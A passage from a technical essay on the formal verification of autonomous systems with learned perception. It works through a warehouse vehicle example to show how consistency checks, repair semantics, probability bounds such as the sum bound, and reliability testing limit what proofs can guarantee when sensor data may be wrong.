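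"All combinations of percepts" here means all combinations of the percepts that the researchers selected by hand, so the proofs don't cover any percept they left out. The proof about holding position also excluded thruster failures. It covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. A related proof that allowed any of three thrusters to fail covered 16,609 states and took almost 80 minutes. To prove that a satellite recovers from a failure, the researchers let only one thruster fail, because the conditions for the other two made the state space too large.

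The cruise-control scenario builds on a proof by Loos and colleagues that cars do not collide if the follower accelerates only when the gap satisfies a certain inequality. The inequality involves both cars' positions, speeds and braking limits, as well as the reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursues goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and follows the lane rules of the British highway code. They proved that it accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe and changes lane only when it believes the change is safe. This is the stronger kind of property, so a car that receives no report about the gap does not accelerate.

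Together, the two proofs rule out collisions only if the belief "safe" is true, which Dennis and colleagues assume. Suppose a programmer calculated the required gap without including the distance the car covers during its reaction time. At 30 metres per second and a reaction time of one second, the gap would be at least 30 metres too short. The software would report "safe" too early, and the proof about the agent would still hold.

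### The case for separating the claims

Dennis and colleagues argue that any guarantee about the world has preconditions, and that these can be so deep inside an executable model that even its modellers overlook them. Stating these preconditions as separate formulas lets others dispute them. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that developers rarely document such assumptions in full.

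They also argue from accountability. The agent often replaces a pilot or operator, and a regulator will want to know whether it decides as a person would, given the same information. After an accident, investigators can check separately whether the decision was wrong and whether the information was wrong. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, design a system around this separation, confining neural networks to tasks such as classifying images and leaving the main decisions to an agent that engineers can model-check. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store turns away from its next waypoint, and the operator asks why. The system replies that an obstacle was reported and can include the camera image. If the image shows only a shadow, the operator knows that perception was at fault.

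People near the machine care about what it does to them, whatever it believed. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". This is a serious limitation, because a vehicle with a covered camera never drives over anything it believes to be a person, simply because it never forms that belief. Proofs of this kind therefore cannot show that a good detector is safer than a bad one.

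With learned perception, the missing premise is usually known to be false, like the axiom ReportedPerson ⊑ Person. The theorem about the search robot remains a valid implication, but a detector that sometimes misses people does not meet its condition. Dennis and colleagues recognise that sensors will probably come with reliability figures instead of guarantees. They propose theorems that assume the data are correct 98 per cent of the time, though the conclusion in their example is still about how often the agent never *believes* it has reached a bad state.

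The premise is also becoming more important. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that developers often use learned components for sensing and managing beliefs. It adds that a popular approach, storing beliefs as text for a language model to process, may be unreliable. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) lists probabilistic verification among the trends in its field. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) derives bounds on the probability of error for whole systems.

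Another response is to assume less about the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption about a network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. Proving that the network satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) similarly calls for assumptions that a system can check efficiently while it runs.

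The assumption that the sensor is right is not of that kind, because checking it requires the ground truth. An assumption that is only about the network's outputs can be checked, but it would help little in the warehouse. Whenever the network reports litter on a path, the object might be a person, so the weakest safe assumption would rule out all such reports.

### Leaving uncertain percepts unknown

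*Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2016) lets a robot treat a percept as unknown when it knows the percept is doubtful, instead of forcing it to be true or false. Before acting, the robot considers what would happen under each combination of truth values for the percepts it cannot resolve. In safety-critical situations, it must not take an action that could break a rule under even one of these combinations.

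Suppose the warehouse camera reports litter on the path but marks the label as uncertain. If the object is a person, driving over it breaks a rule. Stopping breaks no rule in either case, provided the rules allow stopping for litter, so the vehicle stops. A vehicle that drives unless it derives StopFor(o) would drive on. Qu and Veres reverse that default for uncertain percepts. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each uncertain percept and passes a million at twenty.

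To check the rules quickly, Qu and Veres model them as a Boolean evolution system. Each rule has a condition and sets a variable to true or false when the condition holds. All rules whose conditions hold fire at once, and the process repeats. Take these two rules:

- a → ¬b ∧ c
- ¬b → ¬c

Suppose a is true and the other variables are unknown. The first step makes b false and c true. In the second step, the first rule sets c to true again while the second rule sets it to false, so the system is inconsistent. Under the strict definition, a system is also inconsistent if a rule reverses a value known at the start or set in an earlier step. A system is stable if its values always eventually stop changing.

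The consistency check looks for a reachable state in which two rules with opposite effects can both fire. For a consistent system, the stability check finds the states that lead only to themselves, works backwards to every state that can lead to them, and tests whether all the starting states are included. Both checks use binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of states compactly without listing each one.

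In their example, a household robot sees something rolling across a table, which may be a glass or only a patch of light. If the percepts for both are true, every option conflicts with the robot's goals. Doing nothing lets the glass fall and break, but reaching out means handling an object that is not there. The conflict prompts the robot to consult further sensors, and their readings can lead it to withdraw either percept. The stability check finds a different fault when the robot is given added rules to stop the object if it will end up useless and otherwise leave it alone. Stopping the glass keeps it useful, so the robot should leave it alone. But then the glass falls and becomes useless, so the robot should stop it, and the reasoning never settles.

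Qu and Veres measured speed on a synthetic chain of rules, not on the household example. The chain had up to 352 variables and about 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ reachable states. At that size, checking consistency took 2.2 seconds with standard temporal-logic formulas and under a millisecond with the new algorithms. Checking stability took 73 seconds with the formulas and 22 milliseconds with the new algorithms. The new algorithms would be fast enough to run between camera images, but a regular chain is a favourable case, and decision diagrams can grow exponentially for less orderly rules.

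The protection depends on the robot flagging the right percepts as uncertain, which Qu and Veres assume it can do. If the detector labels a worker "litter" with a high score and the software treats that label as known, the robot never evaluates the possibility that the object is a person. A missed person is a harder case because there is no percept to flag. Engineers could have the robot always treat "someone is on the path whom the camera has missed" as unknown, but then it would never move, just as if it waited for proof of a clear path.

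Qu and Veres do allow for some mistakes among the known values. A relaxed version of their definition lets the rules overturn an initial value, and in one of their examples a variable that starts as true ends as false in a stable state. But this happens only if the rules derive the opposite of what perception reported, and the warehouse rules do not do that for the mislabelled worker.

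## Which perception errors cause a contradiction

Mislabelling the worker as litter would have caused a contradiction with the warehouse axioms if another sensor had also reported Person(o). Engineers can therefore use a reasoner to detect perception errors. After each camera image, the reasoner checks whether the perceived ABox is consistent with the TBox and raises an alarm if it is not. How useful the alarm is depends on which errors cause contradictions.

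### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that at least one axiom or perceived fact is false of the actual warehouse, because otherwise the warehouse would be a model of the knowledge base. Consistency proves only that some model satisfies the axioms and perceived facts, and that model need not be the actual warehouse.

Let T be the TBox, and suppose its axioms are true. Let G be the perceived facts that are true and F the perceived facts that are false. T and G are always consistent, because the warehouse satisfies both. The check therefore detects an error exactly when T, G and F together have no model.

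If F is empty, meaning perception reports no false facts, no contradiction can arise, however many true facts are missing. Whether a false fact causes a contradiction also depends on the other facts perception reports. For example, Litter(o) is consistent with the rules by itself but not together with Person(o). Missing a true fact can therefore hide a false one that would have contradicted it.

If an axiom is false, a contradiction can occur even when perception has made no mistake. For example, a system with the axiom that litter never moves will reach a contradiction when it correctly perceives a moving plastic bag as litter.

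### Wrong labels, missed objects and invented objects

Under the original warehouse TBox, the only reports that contradict each other are Person(a) and Litter(a) about the same object a. A detector that gives each object a single label never produces such a pair, so the check catches none of its errors.

Adding axioms can expose a perception error only if the error makes the report impossible, and many dangerous errors produce reports that could be true of another scene. For example, the axiom Person ⊓ ∃on.Wall ⊑ ⊥ states that nobody stands on a wall. If the detector mistakes a safety poster for a person q and also reports on(q,w) and Wall(w), the check fails and the vehicle can discard the report. If the detector mistakes a shadow on the path for a person, the report still passes, because people do stand on paths. Similarly, the motion axiom exposes the error when a worker is labelled as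 litter and a sensor reports that they are moving, but not when the worker is crouching motionless over a dropped box.

Missed detections are harder to catch. The axiom MovingForklift ⊑ ∃drivenBy.Person requires a driver, but if the detector reports a moving forklift and no driver, the knowledge base stays consistent, because the driver could be someone the ABox does not name. A consistency check can catch a miss only if software first turns it into a positive statement. For example, the software might write Free(p) whenever the detector finds nothing on path p, and the TBox might contain Free ⊓ Occupied ⊑ ⊥. If the detector then misses an object on the path and a pressure mat reports Occupied(p), the false statement Free(p) causes a contradiction.

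### Two sensors that disagree

If the vehicle also has a thermal camera, the ordinary camera can report Litter(o) while the thermal camera reports Person(o). The perceived ABox is then {Litter(o), Person(o), on(o,p), Path(p)}. Because of the axiom Person ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥, the knowledge base has no model, so it entails every statement, including both StopFor(o) and DriveOver(o).

The contradiction appears only if the software recognises that both cameras have detected the same object. If it gives the thermal detection a separate name, o′, then Person(o′) and Litter(o) describe a person next to some litter, and the check passes.

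A conflict set is a subset of the ABox that contradicts the TBox and becomes consistent if any one of its facts is removed. Here the only conflict set is {Person(o), Litter(o)}. The reasoner can also derive a contradiction from all four facts, through StopFor and DriveOver, but those four are not a conflict set because they still contradict the TBox if either of the other two facts is removed.

A repair is a largest subset of the ABox that is consistent with the TBox: adding back any of the removed facts would restore a contradiction. Every repair must omit at least one fact from each conflict set, as *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains. The warehouse ABox has two repairs:

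- {Person(o), on(o,p), Path(p)}
- {Litter(o), on(o,p), Path(p)}

### Reasoning from the repairs

In *Inconsistency-Tolerant Querying of Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu and Bourgaux compare several ways to draw conclusions from such repairs. Brave semantics accepts a conclusion if it follows from at least one repair. AR semantics (for "ABox repair") requires it to follow from every repair. IAR semantics requires it to follow from the intersection of all repairs, which contains only the facts that are in no conflict set.

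We can see the difference between AR and IAR by adding the axioms Person ⊑ SlowFor and Litter ⊑ SlowFor, so that the vehicle slows down as it approaches a person or litter. The intersection of the repairs is {on(o,p), Path(p)}.

| Conclusion | Brave | AR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnPath(o) | yes | yes | yes |
| SlowFor(o) | yes | yes | no |
| StopFor(o) | yes | no | no |
| DriveOver(o) | yes | no | no |

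AR semantics yields SlowFor(o) by cases, because each label leads to it. IAR semantics does not, because both labels are in dispute.

Each brave conclusion follows from a consistent set of reports, but brave conclusions can contradict one another, as StopFor(o) and DriveOver(o) do. Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that AR conclusions, and therefore IAR conclusions, never contradict one another, though they can still be false. Even with true axioms, AR semantics guarantees that its conclusions are true only if some repair consists entirely of true facts, which happens exactly when each false fact contradicts the true ones. IAR semantics guarantees this under a weaker condition, that each false fact belongs to some conflict set.

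Suppose o is a patch of sunlight that has warmed the floor. Both labels are then false, and so is the AR conclusion that the vehicle should slow down for it, which IAR semantics avoids. But if the cameras give the wrong position for o, so that on(o,p) is false, all three semantics still accept OnPath(o), because no axiom or report contradicts it. Bienvenu and Bourgaux describe the facts that IAR semantics keeps as the "surest" in the ABox. That description can be misleading for perceived facts, since a fact may be free of conflict only because no second sensor checks it.

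Cautious reasoning can also lead to dangerous driving. If the control software drives unless AR semantics yields StopFor(o), the vehicle drives, because StopFor(o) follows from only one of the two repairs. Engineers would do better to accept a stop command under brave semantics and require AR or IAR support before the vehicle may drive over something. The vehicle then stops whenever either camera reports a person on the path, though some of these stops will be unnecessary.

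Reasoning from repairs can be slow because each separate conflict multiplies the number of repairs. In a small university example, Bienvenu and Bourgaux obtain twelve repairs from nine facts, and twenty objects with two rival labels each would give over a million. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) lists brave reasoning in EL⊥ as NP-complete and AR reasoning as coNP-complete, so no known algorithm handles all cases in polynomial time. According to the survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), IAR reasoning is tractable in simple members of the DL-Lite family of logics but not in more expressive ones. The warehouse is an easy case because each conflict concerns the labels of one object, so the software can treat objects separately.

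### Why the logic cannot name the faulty sensor

Two situations produce the same four facts about o. Either a worker is on the path and the ordinary camera is wrong, or a heap of packaging is on the path and the thermal camera has picked up heat from a motor underneath. The axioms hold in both. A method that uses only the TBox and the ABox must return the same answer in both situations, so if it attributes the error to one camera, it will be wrong in one of them.

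Engineers who monitor perception systems meet the same limit. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes detecting that a fault exists from identifying which component has it. Its example is a test that compares the obstacles found by a camera with those found by a lidar, a laser scanner. If the test fails, one of the two detectors has failed or the test has raised a false alarm. Finding out which requires combining the results of several tests.

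If a third sensor, such as a second thermal camera, also reports Person(o), the ABox in the plain logic stays the same because it is a set and already contains that fact. To use majority voting, the software must record which sensor reported each fact, and its designers must assume that the majority is right.

Engineers can also rank the reports. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) lets them write rules about which of two conflicting facts to prefer, and the reasoner then uses only the preferred repairs. A rule favouring the thermal camera would leave only the repair with Person(o). Logic cannot show whether that rule is a good one, so the engineers have to test both cameras.

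In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, one for each of five weather effects and one for clear conditions, and ran them on 15 test sets with mixed weather. They built a system that selected, for each detector and class, whether to accept the reports, so as to label as many objects as possible while keeping conflicts below a limit. The only rule about the world was that no object belongs to two classes. Further rules, learned from each detector's training data, removed reports that were likely to be wrong. If an object still had several labels, the system kept the one with the highest score.

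The logical part contributes only the test for conflict. A follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), again uses only one piece of domain knowledge to judge consistency, the rule against double labels. Everything specific to the scene is in the learned rules.

On average, the best version by Leiva and colleagues improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 13.6 per cent over the best single detector. On the hardest test set it raised F1 only from 0.18 to 0.21, with an accuracy of 0.11. This version did equally well without the final step, which chooses between labels by score, and this suggests that its labels had almost no conflicts left. A set of labels can thus be nearly free of contradiction and still be mostly wrong. The experiment also used the annotated images to work out which detections belonged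 to the same object, and a vehicle in operation has no such annotations.

### Learned reasoners that tolerate contradictions

Another response to contradictory data is to replace the reasoner with a learned approximation. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2025) presents EBR, a system that represents every name in the knowledge base by a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that stated facts receive high scores. EBR counts a fact as true if its score reaches a threshold, and finds the members of compound classes by set operations, such as intersection for "and".

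On clean data, EBR with long enough lists gave almost the same answers as conventional reasoners. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues then added random false statements to the data. The conventional reasoners Pellet and HermiT could not answer on the datasets that became inconsistent, while EBR's answers still largely matched the correct ones. EBR did not always do better than a simpler reasoner that also tolerates contradictions. When four programs learned class definitions from the Vicodi dataset with 10 per cent inconsistency, two did better with EBR than with the simpler reasoner and two did worse.

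EBR does not prove these answers. A fact can score above the threshold without following from the knowledge base, and EBR may classify a stated fact as false. Its training data include facts and simple inclusions such as Person ⊑ Protected, but no disjointness axioms, so nothing prevents it from placing o in both Person and Litter. It also cannot recover a worker whom the detector missed, because it works only with individuals that already have names. Random noise is an easier test than a detector that repeatedly makes the same mistake, because EBR may well learn a regular mistake as a pattern during training.

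### What a passed check is worth

Suppose 2 per cent of readings are erroneous, 30 per cent of the erroneous readings contradict the TBox, and correct readings never do. Out of 10,000 readings, 200 are erroneous. The check catches 60 of these and lets 140 through, along with all 9,800 correct readings. The error rate among passed readings is

140 / 9,940 = 1.41 per cent.

In general, if e is the share of readings that are wrong and d is the share of wrong readings that the check catches, the error rate among passed readings is e(1 − d) / (1 − ed). This is a conditional probability, and some probabilistic description logics apply the same conditioning to whole knowledge bases. The check in the example removes a little under a third of the risk. It would have to catch about 99.5 per cent of errors to reduce the error rate among passed readings to one in ten thousand. Because d depends on which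 errors the sensors make, no reasoner can compute it from the axioms, and engineers have to measure it.

False alarms hardly change the error rate among passed readings, but they make each alarm weaker evidence of an error. If 1 per cent of correct readings also trigger a contradiction, perhaps because of moving plastic bags, the error rate rises only to 1.42 per cent, but 98 of the 158 alarms are false.

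### Errors that both sensors share

A second sensor can raise d considerably, provided it fails on different objects. Let each camera mislabel 2 per cent of objects, with only "person" and "litter" to choose from. If exactly one camera is wrong, the labels conflict. If both are wrong, they agree on the same false label and the check passes. The benefit then depends on how many objects both cameras get wrong:

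| Objects that both cameras mislabel, per 10,000 | Conflicts | Error rate when the cameras agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 392 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 360 | 0.21% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.02% |
| 200 (identical errors) | 0 | 2.00% |

The individual cameras are equally accurate in every row. If their errors were independent, agreement between them would be about fifty times as reliable as a single camera. Sixteen additional shared errors per 10,000 objects make the remaining error rate five times as high. If the cameras always fail together, the second one does not improve reliability.

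Components can share an error for ordinary reasons. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* gives the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that both report the same wrong label, so comparing them detects nothing. The paper's "Weak-OR" model of a test allows for this, because the test can pass or fail when all the components it compares have failed. Its "Noisy-OR" model doesn't, because it multiplies the probabilities of missing each failure. If the probability of missing each failure is 0.1, the model gives a probability of 0.01 for missing both, which makes a double failure seem easier to detect than a single one. But if two cameras make the same mistake, a test that compares them is certain to miss it.

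*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) recommends combining many different tests, since each detects only some failures. For the warehouse, this is a reason to add a pressure mat rather than another camera. The mat can fail too, but darkness and grey jackets do not affect it.

### When satisfying the constraints is enough

For some problems, passing a consistency check certifies the answer. In Sudoku, the solver fills a grid of 81 cells so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Some digits, called the givens, are already in place, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. A completed grid that keeps the givens and obeys the rules must therefore be that solution.

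Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue on this basis in *Position* that a symbolic checker should inspect every answer from a neural solver when constraints are strict and quick to check. They cite AKOrN, a neural solver that fails on about 10.5 per cent of test puzzles with fewer givens than its training puzzles usually had. A checker detects a broken rule in under a microsecond, and a conventional solver can then take over. The guarantee does not depend on any statistics about AKOrN.

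That guarantee depends on true rules, correct givens and a single solution. The warehouse lacks the last two. Its givens come from cameras, and even if every given except the label of o is correct, the axioms allow o to be either a person or litter on the path.

Sudoku also loses its guarantee if a network reads the givens from an image. Kong and colleagues discuss NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits and a logic solver completes the grid. The completed grid satisfies every constraint "given perceived inputs", and the remaining failures occur in perception rather than reasoning.

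*Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues, 2020) uses the rules to correct some of these misreadings. Its baseline takes the network's most likely digit for each given, so a single misread digit prevents the solver from finding the correct solution. In the improved version, the solver receives the network's probabilities for all digits and searches for the valid grid that maximizes the product of the givens' probabilities.

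Suppose the network gives one cell a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.39 for 1, while another given in the same row is a 7 with probability 0.99. The rules don't allow both to be 7. Reading the first cell as a 1 makes the product of the two probabilities about 0.39, whereas keeping it as a 7 and changing the other cell makes it at most 0.006, so the solver chooses the 1 if the rest of the grid allows it. A further version rejects the chosen givens and searches again if they allow a second solution. Mulamba and colleagues report that these methods far outperform the baseline. Sudoku suits them well because each cell shares a row, column or block with 20 others, so a misread digit has many chances to cause a conflict.

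Even so, some misreadings go undetected. For example, the network might confidently read every 1 as a 7 in a puzzle whose givens include several 1s but no 7. Swapping two digits throughout a Sudoku grid never breaks a rule, so the misread puzzle still has exactly one solution. The solver finds it and the checker accepts it, even though 18 of the 81 cells contain the wrong digit.

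## How error rates pass through valid inference

The proof of StopFor(o) guarantees that the vehicle should stop, provided every axiom and fact in the proof is true. Engineers who have tested the detector know only how often its facts are false. Using probability theory, they can combine that error rate with the proof to limit how often the conclusion can be wrong.

A case is one encounter between the vehicle and an object, picked at random from a year of operation. The uncertainty of a premise in a proof is the probability that it is false in such a case. Axioms have uncertainties too. If one encounter in a thousand is with a discarded lithium battery, the axiom Litter ⊑ DriveOver is false in 0.1 per cent of cases.

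### The sum bound

Write U(φ) for the uncertainty of a statement φ, and suppose that the premises φ₁, …, φₙ entail the conclusion ψ. Then:

U(ψ) ≤ U(φ₁) + … + U(φₙ)

The proof starts from the soundness theorem, by which ψ is true in every case where all the premises are true. So wherever ψ is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false, because the sum counts a case twice if two premises are false in it. The logician Ernest Adams built a probability logic on this bound, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing in 1966.

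For the vehicle, suppose that Person(o) is false in 2 per cent of cases, on(o,p) in 1 per cent, and Path(p), which comes from a map, in 0.1 per cent. If the axioms always hold, StopFor(o) is false in at most 3.1 per cent of cases, the sum of these rates. The actual rate may be lower, since a conclusion can be right even when a premise is wrong. For example, if the detector labels a dog as a person, the vehicle should still stop.

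Without further information, the sum of the premises' uncertainties is the tightest upper bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. If the premises are consistent and the proof needs every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal that sum. This happens when no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. Adams and Levine point out in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if a proof needs 100 premises, each with a 1 per cent uncertainty, the conclusion may have probability zero.

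A premise adds less to the uncertainty of a conclusion that can also be proved without it. Suppose o stands where paths p and q cross, so that the ABox contains both on(o,p) and on(o,q). Each has an uncertainty of 4 per cent, Person(o) has an uncertainty of 1 per cent, and the map and the axioms are certain. The three uncertainties sum to 9 per cent, but StopFor(o) follows from Person(o) and either one of the other two facts, so its uncertainty is at most 5 per cent. If the errors were independent, its uncertainty would be about 1.2 per cent.

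### How much depends on whether errors coincide

Suppose a conclusion needs 20 facts, each wrong with probability 1 per cent. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 20 per cent. It is 18.2 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) if the errors are independent, and 1 per cent if all 20 facts are wrong in the same cases, perhaps because they come from one camera with a dirty lens.

Shared errors therefore help a proof that needs all its facts. They were harmful when two cameras checked each other, and they are harmful when three detectors vote on a label. The table compares the two situations, with a 1 per cent error rate for every fact and every detector, and only two possible labels in the vote:

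| How the errors fall | At least one of 20 facts is wrong | The majority of three detectors is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 18.2% | 0.03% |
| Always in pairs | 10% | 1.5% |
| All together | 1% | 1% |

The 1.5 per cent is surprising because it means a majority vote can do worse than a single detector. It arises if each of the three pairs of detectors errs together in a different 0.5 per cent of cases. Every detector belongs to two pairs, so it errs in 1 per cent of cases, but the majority is wrong whenever any pair errs, which adds up to 1.5 per cent. Adams and Levine prove with linear programming that this is the worst possible pattern.

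Their larger example is a telephone survey in which 1,000 people all say they are Democrats, and each answer has a 2 per cent probability of being false. The conclusion that more than 900 of them are Democrats has up to a 20 per cent probability of being wrong. It reaches 20 per cent if exactly 100 answers are false in one survey out of five and none are false in the others. If the errors are independent, the probability is practically zero.

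Logic alone therefore guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 80 per cent, and any confidence beyond that comes from assuming that the errors are independent. Adams and Levine also found valid inferences in which the probabilities of the premises guarantee nothing about the conclusion without this assumption. They call these inferences "deceptively deductive". An engineer who multiplies error rates is assuming that the cameras' errors are independent, and needs evidence that they are.

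### Probable facts that cannot all be true

In the plain setting, perception software writes a fact into the ABox if its score passes a threshold. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, published in 1961, shows that a high threshold does not guarantee a consistent ABox, even when the scores really are probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* sets it out for a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99:

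1. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.99, so it is rational to believe that ticket 1 loses. The same goes for each of the other 99 tickets.
2. If it is rational to believe each of several things, it is rational to believe all of them together. So it is rational to believe that every ticket loses.
3. It is also rational to believe that one ticket wins, since this is certain.

The beliefs in steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

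In the warehouse version, 100 boxes arrive and, according to the packing list, exactly one contains a battery, but nothing on the outside shows which. The software writes NoBattery(b) for every box b because each fact is 99 per cent probable, and this makes the knowledge base inconsistent. All 100 facts form a single conflict set, so removing any one of them gives a repair, and IAR semantics discards all 100. The contradiction proves that one of the facts is false, but inspecting the sensors will not reveal a fault because none of them has malfunctioned.

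Kyburg rejected the second step, holding that a person may rationally believe each statement without believing their conjunction. A description logic reasoner cannot do this, because a model has to satisfy all the facts in the ABox at once. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly restores conjunction as a "lossy" rule. The sum bound limits the loss to the total of the individual uncertainties, so the conjunction of 100 facts with an uncertainty of 1 per cent each can have an uncertainty of up to 100 per cent. Thresholding discards these numbers, so the reasoner cannot track the loss, which is one motivation for probabilistic description logics.

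In Makinson's paradox of the preface (1965), an author believes every statement in a book but, knowing how often authors err, also believes that at least one of them is false. A vehicle's log raises the same problem in ordinary operation. If the log contains 10,000 labels, each 99 per cent probable, about 100 of them are false on average, and the log may still pass every consistency check.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong input

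The sum bound needs an uncertainty for each premise, and the figure that engineers most often have to hand is the detector's accuracy, the share of all objects that it labels correctly. Suppose the vehicle's test set contains 10,000 objects. The confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each true class as each class, is:

| True class | Reported as person | Reported as litter | Total |
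|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Litter | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Accuracy is (95 + 9,801) / 10,000, or 98.96 per cent. A program that ignored the camera and classified everything as litter would score 99 per cent, even though it would misclassify every person and drive over them.

A proof of DriveOver(o) relies on the premise that an object reported as litter is litter. Of the 9,806 litter reports, 5 concern persons, so the uncertainty of this premise is 0.05 per cent, and the bound for DriveOver(o) is excellent. A proof of StopFor(o) relies on the premise that an object reported as a person is a person. Of the 194 person reports, 99 are false, so the uncertainty of this premise is 51 per cent. Both figures are far from the 1.04 per cent that the accuracy suggests.

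A worker in front of the vehicle cares about a third figure, the share of people it meets that it drives over. The detector reads 5 of the 100 people as litter, so if all these objects lie on paths, that share is 5 per cent. This is consistent with the 0.05 per cent, which divides the same five people by the number of litter reports instead of the number of people. The 0.05 per cent is small because litter is 99 times as common as people, whatever the detector's quality.

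Base rates, the frequencies of the true classes, also change while the detector stays the same. On a busy shift, 1,000 of 10,000 objects might be persons. The same detector then reads 50 persons and 8,910 pieces of litter as litter. The uncertainty of a litter report rises from 0.05 to 0.56 per cent, although the detector still misreads 5 per cent of persons and its accuracy barely changes. An uncertainty used in the sum bound therefore applies only to a particular detector in a particular place, and a safety case also has to state how many people the vehicle encounters.

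### What testing can support

Five errors in a test on 100 people do not establish an error rate of 5 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, such a test would still produce five errors or fewer about one time in seventeen. The rate of rare errors is harder to estimate, because a test may produce none.

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers reject every p for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The largest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 per cent. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, they need about 3 million trials without an error, or about 4.7 million if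 one error occurs.

Only images of people count as trials for bounding how often the detector classifies a person as litter, and the engineers need 3 million of them. If they collect images by recording whatever the vehicle encounters, and one object in a hundred is a person, they need to record 300 million objects.

One in a million per image is also less impressive than it sounds. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p. The probability that it has failed by time t is:

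1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. Under this model, an error rate of one in a million per image means a failure about every 28 hours.

Butler and Finelli considered software that is typically required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

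Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from how fast its failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one program, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding just the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 1.3 years.

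Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves reliability little. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units while the testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in the repaired program takes a long run without failures. Retraining a detector on its mistakes is such a repair, and it changes the network's response to every image, so a failure-free record from before the retraining does not apply to the retrained network.

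These arguments do not set one numerical limit for all systems, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had credited them with one. They wrote that evidence always supports a claim together with a level of confidence in it. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether the "oracle" that decides if an output was correct is itself trustworthy. For a detector, the oracle is usually a human annotator. If annotators mislabel one image in a thousand, a detector's agreement with them on 3 million images does not show that its error rate is one in a million.

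Engineers still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect regard doing so as a temptation to self-delusion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. The case for quantifying errors in learned perception is strong because they are common enough to count. A few thousand well-chosen images will show whether a detector misreads 5 per cent of persons or 1 per cent, but it is difficult to establish an error rate of one in a million.

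Proof and testing also support different kinds of claim. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the probability that a program is perfect from a bound on how often it fails. A proof about the warehouse rules is evidence that the program applying them is perfect, and a small program with verified rules may well have no faults. Nobody expects the detector to be perfect. Better proofs can therefore shrink the terms for the rules in the sum bound, but they don't change the terms for perceived facts, which come from test results.

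### Scores, frames and changed conditions

Tests on groups of reports assign the same uncertainty to every litter report. A detector's scores vary from object to object and might give a better estimate for each report if they are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. Engineers check calibration by grouping annotated detections by score and counting the correct labels in each group. They can then adjust any scores that differ from the measured fraction of correct labels.

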